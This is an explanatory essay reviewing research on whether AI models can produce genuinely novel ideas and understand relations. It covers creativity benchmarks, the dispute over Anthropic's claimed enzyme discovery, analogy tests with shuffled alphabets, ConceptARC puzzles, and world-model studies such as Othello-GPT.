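In most research, nobody can write a program that recognises a good result. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

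One would expect this split if search depends on its evaluator. An agent can run its code to see whether it crashes, but it has no similar test for whether an experiment answers the question or whether the answer is interesting. However, two case studies can't establish that the lack of such a test caused the failures, and both models are older than Astra.

People can evaluate attempts, but only slowly. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, in which thirty experts refereed 39 attempts by AI systems at ten research problems, with two or three referees for each attempt. Seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. The referees could also judge novelty and exposition, which Lean can't. But refereeing 5,000 samples in the same way would take at least 10,000 reports, so a system that depends on such judgements can't rely on huge numbers of attempts.

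### When pursuing the objective gets in the way

An evaluator can judge every finished result correctly and still mislead the search for a good one. Lehman and Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in mazes. An evolutionary algorithm bred the neural networks that steered the robots. In one condition, it favoured networks whose robots finished closer to the exit, measured by straight-line distance. In the other, called novelty search, it favoured networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished, regardless of the exit.

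The harder maze was deceptive, meaning that moving closer to the exit led a robot into dead ends. To get out, it first had to move away. The search for the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search in 39. In an easier maze, novelty search was also faster, averaging about 18,000 evaluations compared with 56,000.

Novelty search still depended on the experimenters' choices. They measured novelty by the robot's final position, which is what matters in a maze. They also had to check whether a robot had reached the exit, so they had removed the objective from T but kept it in E. And they compared novelty search with one particular objective. Rewarding robots for reducing the remaining distance along the correct path would not have led them into dead ends, although measuring that distance would require already knowing the way out.

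The walls also helped by limiting the number of new places a robot could reach, so looking for new places eventually led to the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside the maze, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. Text is more like the open maze, because there are endless new strings and almost all of them are worthless. ShinkaEvolve, a program-search system that Sakana AI released in 2025, therefore uses novelty only as a filter. It rejects proposed programs that are too similar to those it already has, then scores the rest on the task.

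## How new the output of language models is

Language models routinely produce new text. If a model has ten plausible choices for each of the next 20 tokens, it can produce 10²⁰ different passages. A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ passages of that length, or one in ten million of the possible passages, so the model's output will usually be new unless the model strongly favours memorised text.

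A language model can write new passages because training adjusts the same weights on every passage, rather than adding each one to a store for the model to look up. What the model learns from one passage therefore affects its predictions elsewhere, and it can combine facts that no training passage combines. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Spies have little to do with shoes, but both are linked to the word "sneakers". A model that had learned the two links from different texts could write the riddle without having read it.

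But new wording is weak evidence of a new idea, as Boden's sentence about deckchairs on a mountain top shows. Researchers have therefore compared models' output with their training examples, people's answers to the same task, other models' answers and text on the web. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

### Choosing the punchline first

"Sneakers" comes last in the riddle, but the writer has to think of it before writing "shoes" and "spies". Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training is poor at teaching a network to make this kind of choice in advance. They tested this on four artificial tasks, small enough that they could check every output against the training examples.

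In the simplest task, sibling discovery, each "parent" has a set of "children". Each training example is a triple that lists two children and then the parent they share. The network has to work out which children belong to which parent from these triples alone, and then write new triples. The parent corresponds to the punchline. A second task asks for three items that are all linked to one another. The other two tasks are closer to Boden's exploratory creativity. In these, the network writes a scrambled list of links that can be rearranged into a single circle or a single line. Changing only the names of the items doesn't count as a new answer, just as renaming a story's characters doesn't give it a new plot.

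The score for all four tasks is

algorithmic creativity = (different outputs that are both correct and absent from the training examples) / (all outputs sampled).

Suppose a model writes 100 triples. Of these, 40 are copies of training examples, 20 are wrong, and the other 40 are correct and new but include only 10 different ones. The model scores 10/100, or 0.10.

The efficient way to write a triple is to pick a parent and then two of its children. With 100 parents and 20 children each, this requires learning 2,000 links. But in next-token training, the network receives the true earlier tokens at every step, so when it predicts the parent, which comes last, it only has to find the one that both children share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Once the network has learned this shortcut,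 training on the last token no longer teaches it to choose a parent at the start. It must then learn which children can follow which, about 40,000 pairs in all.

The argument is about how much data a network needs, since a model that writes one token at a time can in principle set up a punchline perfectly. The probability of any text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so next-token prediction can represent any distribution over texts. Large models also learn some planning from next-token training. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, chose rhyme words before it began writing the lines.

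To remove the shortcut, Nagarajan and colleagues added "teacherless" training, in which the network predicts all the tokens of an example at once, with placeholders where the earlier tokens would be. This raised the score of Gemma, a Google model with two billion weights, nearly fivefold on the two tasks about finding links, but it did little or nothing for small models. They also tried a diffusion model, which starts from a blank sequence and fills it in over several steps, in no fixed order. It scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. In most settings, the next-token models lost points mainly by repeating training examples.

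In a further experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues put a meaningless random string, or seed, in front of every training example, then gave the trained model new seeds. Its output varied even when the program always took the most likely token. Without seeds, Gemma scored close to zero, even with ordinary temperature sampling. A seed may let the network start from one idea instead of spreading its probabilities over the first words of many. The researchers say they don't yet understand why arbitrary seeds work.

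These findings may apply less to the models people use, because the experiments left out reinforcement learning and written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can note down "sneakers" and then compose the riddle, so the choice comes before the words that depend on it. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing out candidates is efficient when there are very many of them, but they didn't test this. They also expect the gap to shrink as training data grows, and in a trial with news summaries, the larger models gained only slightly in variety. The next-token handicap is real in small models with limited data and may contribute to repetitiveness in larger ones, but it doesn't set a limit on what a deployed model can come up with.

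### Tests designed for people

Psychologists measure creative ability with the Alternative Uses Task, which J. P. Guilford developed in the 1960s. Participants list unusual uses for a familiar object, such as a brick. Raters may count the uses and the categories they fall into, and score how rare or inventive each use is. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, partly because many people gave some dull answers, but the best human answers matched or beat the chatbots' answers.

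The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. Olson and colleagues introduced it in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021). Participants name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. It represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the company that the word keeps in a large body of text, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair. This is close to 1 for words used in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The score is

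100 × the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs.

For just three words, "cat", "dog" and "violin", the similarities might be 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.15 for cat and violin, and 0.10 for dog and violin. The distances would then be 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, which average 0.65, so the score would be 65. If "tax" replaced "dog" and had a similarity of 0.10 to "cat" and 0.05 to "violin", the distances would be 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95, and the score would rise to 90. People average about 78 on the full test.

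In the largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used the answers of 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead. Chen and Ding (2023) had earlier found that GPT-4 scored above 96% of people on the same test. Differences in prompts, sampling settings and human participants probably explain some of the gap between the two results. Both studies tested models that are now old. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, report that language models now routinely beat the human average on this test, but that such scores often fail to predict how well models do at creative writing or coming up with scientific ideas.

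The link between naming words with distant meanings and being creative might be weaker for models than for people. In people, this skill may go along with other abilities that matter for creative work, but a model can have it without the others. For example, a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary could do well at the task, although it couldn't judge or use an idea.

The test also scores each list separately, so it can't detect a model that gives everyone the same list. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's lists. The most common word among people was "car", at about 1.4%.

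Another problem is that both tests are well known, and many unusual uses for bricks are already on the web. A model can repeat one from its training text and still score high on originality, because the raters compare its answer with the other participants' answers. People can also repeat uses they have read about, but they have read far less than a model has.

### Connecting things that have no known connection

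Schapiro and colleagues avoided familiar test items in two ways. In the first version of their study, they trained models of various sizes on an artificial network of concepts joined by labelled links. They then asked each model for a path between two concepts, specifying labels that the path had to include and others that it had to avoid. The scores were

novelty = (weight × number of links) + (weight × average surprise of the labels),

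utility = (1 + weight × number of required labels) × (1 + weight × number of forbidden labels), or zero if the path breaks any rule,

creativity = novelty × utility, averaged over all the requests.

The surprise of a label is −ln of its frequency. Suppose every weight is 1 and a path has three links, whose labels each make up 10% of all labels. The path's novelty is 3 for the links plus 2.3 for the surprise, or 5.3. If the request has one required and one forbidden label, the utility is 2 × 2 = 4, and novelty times utility is 21.2. If any link is false, this product is zero.

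Creativity rose with model size and computing power. For a given amount of computing, wide networks with few layers did better than narrow ones with many, up to a point. As the requests got harder, the models failed more often by breaking the rules than by producing paths with little novelty. Schapiro and colleagues also found a trade-off between novelty and utility that persisted in larger models, which they took as a reason to doubt the long-term creative potential of current language models.

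That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Some of the trade-off follows from the scoring, because a longer path counts as more novel but has more links that could be wrong. If a model gets each link right 95% of the time, independently, then 86% of its three-link paths are valid, compared with 60% of its ten-link paths. At 99% accuracy, the figures are 97% and 90%. Anyone who sometimes makes mistakes would face the same trade-off, and it gets milder as accuracy improves.

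A later version of the study tested 35 existing models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a benchmark called KOMBINE. The benchmark gives each model two well-known things or people, drawn at random from the database Wikidata, that have no established connection. In the association task, the model links them through a chain of true statements. In the analogy task, it finds a structure they share and uses it to invent a new concept. In the blending task, it finds an abstract description that fits both and merges them into something new, such as a market colony that evolves its exchange protocols.

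Here utility is a yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer follows the rules of the task. Surprise measures the distance in meaning between the things the answer connects. To score originality, Schapiro and colleagues compared each added element with the five closest elements in the pool of answers to the same pair, so a model loses points for elements similar to those in other answers. This addresses the weakness that let GPT-4 Turbo name the ocean repeatedly. Because the pairs are random, a model is also unlikely to have a complete answer to copy from its training text, at least until people publish answers to these pairs.

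The models were 10 to 16 percentage points better at finding associations and analogies than at finding blends. They were worst at finding an abstract description that fit both things. People scored lower than nearly every model on all three tasks.

The human sample was small and not especially creative. Schapiro and colleagues recruited 120 adults online and kept 75 after screening for AI use. Each did five items per task, and a skipped item counted as zero. Scientists and artists might well do better. Connecting two random things through true statements also favours language models, because it rewards encyclopaedic memory and they were trained on most encyclopaedias.

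The judging is another weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether statements were true, and a panel of three language models judged the analogies and blends. Even when the panel was unanimous, it agreed with human judgement only 75% of the time. Restricting the results to unanimous verdicts hardly changed the ranking of the models, but that check wouldn't reveal a preference all three judges shared, such as one for the way language models write.

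Human and model answers differed more clearly in content than in score. In the association task, models more often named people and places, such as Galileo or London, and linked them with relations like "wrote" or "named after". Humans more often used physical objects, such as rocks, and relations of movement, such as "leads to". Using both humans and models would give a wider range of ideas than using either alone, even if the models scored higher.

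### The same idea many times over

KOMBINE also found that different models, given the same two things, often produced concepts with matching properties. This happened more often between models from the same company, and more often in blending than in analogy.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found similar repetition in models' answers to ordinary requests. They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real users and studied answers from more than 70 models. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver. Asking a different company's model for a second opinion may therefore add very little variety.

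Training can make this worse. As in the cup of tea example, a model rewarded for giving the majority's choice can learn to give it every time. If several companies reward the answers that most raters like, their models can converge on the same answers without copying each other. Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models and language-model judges track human ratings less well where people's tastes differ. They may give a low score to an answer that some people would love.

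Similarity between outputs matters more for some purposes than for others. One counterexample was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, and it would have been just as good if every model had found the same one. If a thousand people ask for a metaphor and all get one about a river, the answers are all correct but contain very little that is new. Each user sees only one answer and may reasonably find it fresh, so ratings of individual answers don't measure the repetition.

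### How much already exists

Another way to test for novelty is to search for the output in existing text, as Lu and colleagues did in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024). Their program finds every run of at least, say, five words in a passage that also occurs in a huge collection of web text, then computes the share of the passage's words that lie outside these runs. If 30 words of a 100-word poem fall inside matching runs, the share is 0.70. Their Creativity Index adds up these shares over a range of minimum lengths, and a version of it also counts near matches.

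Professional writers scored 66.2% higher on the index than language models, on average. Training models on human preferences lowered their scores by an average of 30.1%, which fits the idea that such training favours safe phrasing. However, the comparison used professional writers and models from 2024 or earlier. The index also measures wording, so it would give a high score to a familiar plot told in fresh sentences and a low score to a new theorem stated in standard mathematical phrases.

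It takes an expert to find borrowed ideas in a language model's output. In a study by Si and colleagues (2024), more than 100 researchers in language processing wrote or reviewed research ideas, and the reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals written by AI, and the experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. The results are compatible because reviewers who rate novelty from memory will miss borrowing from papers they haven't read, and those papers may be in the model's training data. Nagarajan and colleagues mention this dispute as a reason for working with artificial tasks, where they knew every training example. This solves the problem of hidden copying, but the tasks measure a very simple kind of novelty.

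Ideas that seem good on paper can also disappoint when people try them. In a follow-up study, Si and colleagues (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, and the scores of the AI ideas fell more than those of the human ideas. This objection also applies to KOMBINE, because nobody builds the inventions.

### The disputed enzyme system

A dispute in biology shows that these checks are harder when the earlier work is unpublished. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding that the company said its model had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

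Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20, and wrote a report on each of the 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA near one enzyme, counted them, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic called the CRISPR-like system ART, and it occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria.

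Anthropic's claim to novelty is narrower than the headlines suggested. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the new part was the array of repeats and an additional protein whose function is unknown. Anthropic says in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* that its researchers gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory work, while the agents decided which leads to follow. Nobody has yet shown what ART does. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and didn't demonstrate gene editing.

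Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology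 team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

Mestre's dated drafts could settle whether anyone had found the system before, if they describe the repeats and the second protein as well as the enzyme. The RNA molecules are probably the most useful point of comparison. Anthropic found in experiments that cells copy the repeat array into a series of distinct short RNAs. If these are the molecules that Mestre's group had already identified, he had much of what Anthropic presents as new. The agent's literature search doesn't help, because it could only find published work.

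The other claim is that the model found the system without drawing on Mestre's work. This could be true even if Mestre found it first, just as Leibniz developed calculus independently after Newton. Independently rediscovering an unpublished result would be good evidence of the model's ability, since the answer wouldn't have been in any textbook it was trained on.

To check for copying, an outside auditor could search the training data for Mestre's drafts and for any talks or abstracts by his group about the system. Asking the model to recite the drafts would be a weaker test, because a model can learn a fact without memorising the wording. Anthropic could also publish the full instructions and the agents' logs. A log of commands and results is more reliable than the model's own account of its reasoning, because the software running the model records it. If the log shows that the agent read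 the raw DNA and measured the repeats before opening any paper on the subject, the observation probably came from the data. Even then, something learned in training might have drawn the agent's attention to that enzyme among thousands.

If the search were repeated with a model trained before Mestre uploaded anything, a success would close that gap. A failure would be little evidence either way, because models from that time were much weaker. A fairer test would use other systems that biologists described only after the current model's training data ended, and that nobody had discussed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If that description came late enough, the same agents could search for the Stanford system, after a person checked that they had no access to information about it.

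## Finding relations and understanding them

Anthropic called ART "CRISPR-like" because the two systems have a similar pattern of repeats. Finding this relation was not enough to understand ART, because nobody yet knows what it does.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave an influential account of analogy in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). On her account, an analogy pairs the objects in one situation with the objects in another so that the relations between them carry over. One of her examples compares the solar system with an atom, as physicists pictured it in the early twentieth century. If the sun is paired with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, then

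attracts(sun, planet) → attracts(nucleus, electron)

revolves around(planet, sun) → revolves around(electron, nucleus).

In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the nucleus doesn't have to be yellow or hot like the sun, because properties of single objects don't have to carry over. Gentner added that people prefer analogies whose relations are connected to each other. The sun's attraction causes the planets to revolve around it, and a comparison that preserves this causal link is better than one that preserves several unconnected facts.

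### The alphabet in a different order

Douglas Hofstadter devised simple analogy puzzles with strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl. They notice that only the last letter changed, that d comes after c in the alphabet, and that l comes after k. Other answers are defensible. "Change the last letter to d" gives ijd, and "change every c to d" leaves ijk unchanged. But these rules depend on particular letters, while the rule behind ijl uses a relation between letters.

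A language model could answer ijl without a general rule, because its training text contains many copies of the alphabet and many discussions of Hofstadter's puzzles. Suppose the puzzle instead comes with a shuffled alphabet that starts with x y l k w b f z t, continues with n j r q a h v g m, and ends with the other eight letters.

In a reordered alphabet, k comes after l and a comes after q. If xyl changes to xyk, what does jrq change to? The rule is again to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, so the answer is jra. Someone who applied the rule using the ordinary alphabet would answer jrr. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, so a model is very unlikely to have read puzzles that use a given random order.

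Millière and Buckner describe a distinction by the philosopher Nicholas Shea that explains what the shuffled version tests. Some computations work only for particular contents, such as a disposition to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" or the rule "after c comes d". Others apply the same procedure to any content, such as "take the next item in the list". Success with a shuffled alphabet is good evidence of a general procedure. Failure is harder to interpret, because a solver that has the rule can still lose its place in an unfamiliar list.

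### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave analogy problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to people. The letter-string problems used the ordinary alphabet and six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter or sorting a jumbled string. In harder versions, the second string also differed from the first in another way, such as having every letter doubled. GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them.

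Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting its training data, so they introduced a shuffled alphabet and made letters move two places instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and made up alphabets of symbols. They gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to 263 people recruited online, who did 14 problems each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

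| Solver | No added difference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

GPT-3's score with one added difference excludes the symbol alphabets, which were hard for everyone, so it overstates GPT-3's ability. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet became less familiar. On the hardest problems, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet.

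A lightly shuffled alphabet is a weak test of whether a model can use a new letter order. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's sample prompts, the letters b and u are swapped, and the solver must work out what ijkl becomes if aucd becomes auce. The answer is ijkm, as in the ordinary alphabet, so a model could answer correctly without using the new order. This may partly explain why the models' accuracy fell further as more letters moved.

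In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to an earlier version of these results, arguing that the models' difficulty was with counting. To see that a letter has moved two places in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find the positions of the old and new letters, and language models of the time were bad at this. So they let GPT-4 write and run code. In one problem, using the alphabet above, qahv changed to qahm. GPT-4's code gave the letters' positions as 12, 13, 14 and 15 before the change and 12, 13, 14 and 17 after it. GPT-4 inferred that the last letter moves forward two places, and correctly changed kwbf to kwbt.

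With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters moved one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved two. These scores did not differ significantly from those of 196 people on the same types of problem. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. Its mistakes with code were often reasonable. In one sorting problem, xklyw changed to xylkw, and the intended answer for hrqaj was jrqah, which puts the letters in order. But swapping the second and fourth letters also turns xklyw into xylkw, and that rule gives haqrj. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, a rate similar to the one Lewis and Mitchell had found in people.

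The reply shows that GPT-4 could find and apply the rule once it had the positions, since the code didn't supply the rule. With only 60 problems, though, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show that GPT-4 was as good as people. Difficulty with counting also explains errors on the one-place problems less convincingly, because a solver can read the next letter off the printed list. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could generally do this when asked to do nothing else.

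Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on digit matrices, which have little to do with counting. The solver fills the blank in a three-by-three grid of numbers that follow a rule. GPT-4 got 81.0% right when the blank was in the bottom right corner and 47.7% when it could be anywhere. People scored 71.5% and 77.1%, respectively. GPT-4 could locate the blank, and replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score, so the unusual layout seems to have been the problem.

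The other result comes from 18 story problems. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. The solver must then choose which of two stories about a girl in a record shop is the better analogy. In the right one, she suspects that some records are bad and wants to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong one, she wants the records, can't afford them, and only then decides that they are probably boring. In Webb and colleagues' original data, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the better analogy came first, but 61% when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found no such effect in people.

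GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long superseded, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The dispute established that those models had some ability to apply a relation to new material, and that they lost it easily. People depend on familiar material too. Millière and Buckner mention a logic puzzle that people solve more easily when it is about underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. People and these models may therefore differ only in degree.

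Small recent models still show the effect even in the ordinary alphabet. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a Gemma model was given two examples of a change such as bcd to acd, where the first letter moves back one place. It then chose the right first letter only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the last letter correctly. It did much better at moving the last letter forward, presumably because text contains the alphabet forwards far more often than backwards.

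### Right answers from the wrong rule

Reasoning models can write out the positions of letters before they answer, so if counting was the main obstacle, they should do well with shuffled alphabets. Researchers have tested them on related puzzles with numbers and coloured grids. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) used a text version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which each row follows a rule. It lengthened the rows from three items to ten and allowed a thousand values instead of ten. On the parts that required arithmetic, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 8.4%, while the accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell from 74.8% to 65.8%.

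To imitate blurred vision, the researchers then added ten irrelevant properties to each item and replaced each definite value with a range of possibilities, in which the true value had a probability of only 51%. R1's score on whole problems dropped from 82.8% to about 23%, and OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 81.0% to 17.0%. Guessing would score 12.5%. Both models have since been superseded. Without a human comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to models.

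A model can also score highly while using the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, where each number stood for a colour. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right, compared with 73.0% for people, 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

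Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had used. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number standing for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In Gentner's terms, Gemini relied on properties of single objects where the designers intended a spatial relation. When o3 could use code, about 27% of its correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people.

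That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People saw coloured pictures, so the numbers couldn't have misled them, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people working from numbers might take similar shortcuts. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Still, the result undermines the inference that a model with a high score has grasped the intended idea.

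Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates puzzles of this kind and tested newer open-weight models on 1,600 of them, each with ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B had the best average, at 63.5%, but even the best model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues take this to mean that the models struggle to be consistent. But if every grid had an independent 63.5% chance of success, a model would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. A rate near 24% suggests that the model has a reliable rule for some puzzles but not others.

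Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar activity inside the networks even when their rules and scenes were quite different. The concepts that the puzzles were designed to test, such as "inside and outside", had less influence on how similar the activity was. So these networks seem to form abstractions, though not always the intended ones.

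Some 2026 models also find relations that aren't there. In a familiar riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the mother had died instead, the obvious answer would be right: the surgeon is the father. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles with similar look-alikes that have no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the riddles right but only 30.1% of the look-alikes, whereas people did better on the look-alikes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8% and 91.1%, so not all language models have this weakness.

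Analogies between very different domains may be even harder. The puzzles in *ARCANA* (2026) require the solver to match real objects or physical phenomena with changes to an abstract grid. People solved them reliably and did better than models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But the scoring differed for people and models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Three senses of understanding

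The letter strings, matrices, grids and riddles all test relational understanding, which is the ability to grasp relations among words or symbols. The word-naming test measures even less, because its score does not reflect how the words are related.

People also use "understanding" to mean having a model of a subject, which lets someone answer what-if questions about it. It can also mean connecting a word with the things it stands for. For example, someone who can say that moons are to planets as planets are to stars grasps a relation, while someone who can work out how a planet would move around a heavier star has a model. A child who points at Venus and says "planet" has connected the word to the world, but may be unable to do either of those things. An astronomy program can calculate the orbit without using the word.

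### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Millière and Buckner define a world model as an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of a system's surroundings and that the system uses. Both parts of the definition need evidence. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a feature such as the position of a game piece from a network's internal activity. But the network might carry that information without using it, so researchers also change the activity and check whether the output changes as expected.

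The classic example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. In Othello, a player must put a disc on an empty square where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, but the lists give only the squares where players put their discs.

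Probes could nevertheless read the state of the board from the network's activity. When researchers altered the activity so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, the network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This correct response to a small hypothetical change is strong evidence that training on sequences alone can produce a world model in Millière and Buckner's minimal sense.

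The Othello-GPT result is weaker evidence for anything more demanding. Later work they cite found that the model adds up the results of many separate local rules, some of which conflict. They also note that there is no evidence that it plays out future moves on its internal board. Othello is also a closed world with a few exact rules, whereas most of what language models write about is much messier.

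Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, showed that a network can predict well without having the law behind what it predicts. They trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became very accurate at predicting where a planet would be next. In these simulations, planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

F = GMm / r²,

where F is the force between a star of mass M and a planet of mass m, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law answers what-if questions. For a planet on a circular orbit, it implies a speed of √(GM/r), so around a star twice as heavy, a planet on a circle of the same size must move about 1.41 times as fast. Someone who has only fitted a curve to a planet's past positions can continue the curve, but can't work this out.

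To see which of these the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. A network that had Newton's law in a usable form should have needed very few examples. But the forces this network predicted were wrong, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. When they trained Othello networks further to output boards, the networks often gave a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

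The two lines of research are compatible. Predicting legal moves requires a lot of information about the board, so training favours a network that tracks it. Predicting a planet's next position doesn't require knowing the force, because the earlier positions are enough to continue the orbit. Each network learned what its training objective rewarded. The first didn't need the board details it missed, and the second didn't need the law.

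Vafa and colleagues' test could also miss relevant information that a network contains, because it measures only how easily the network learns to output forces from a few examples. Their orbit network was trained only on coordinates, while a language model is trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, so the more relevant question for a language model is whether it can use that law.

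### Explaining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that a few exam questions can test a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and good questions catch most of them. If models misunderstand in ways that no person would, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

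Mancoridis and colleagues tested several models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but they made many more mistakes when they had to recognise examples of the same concepts, produce new ones or edit them. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised the mistake when asked.

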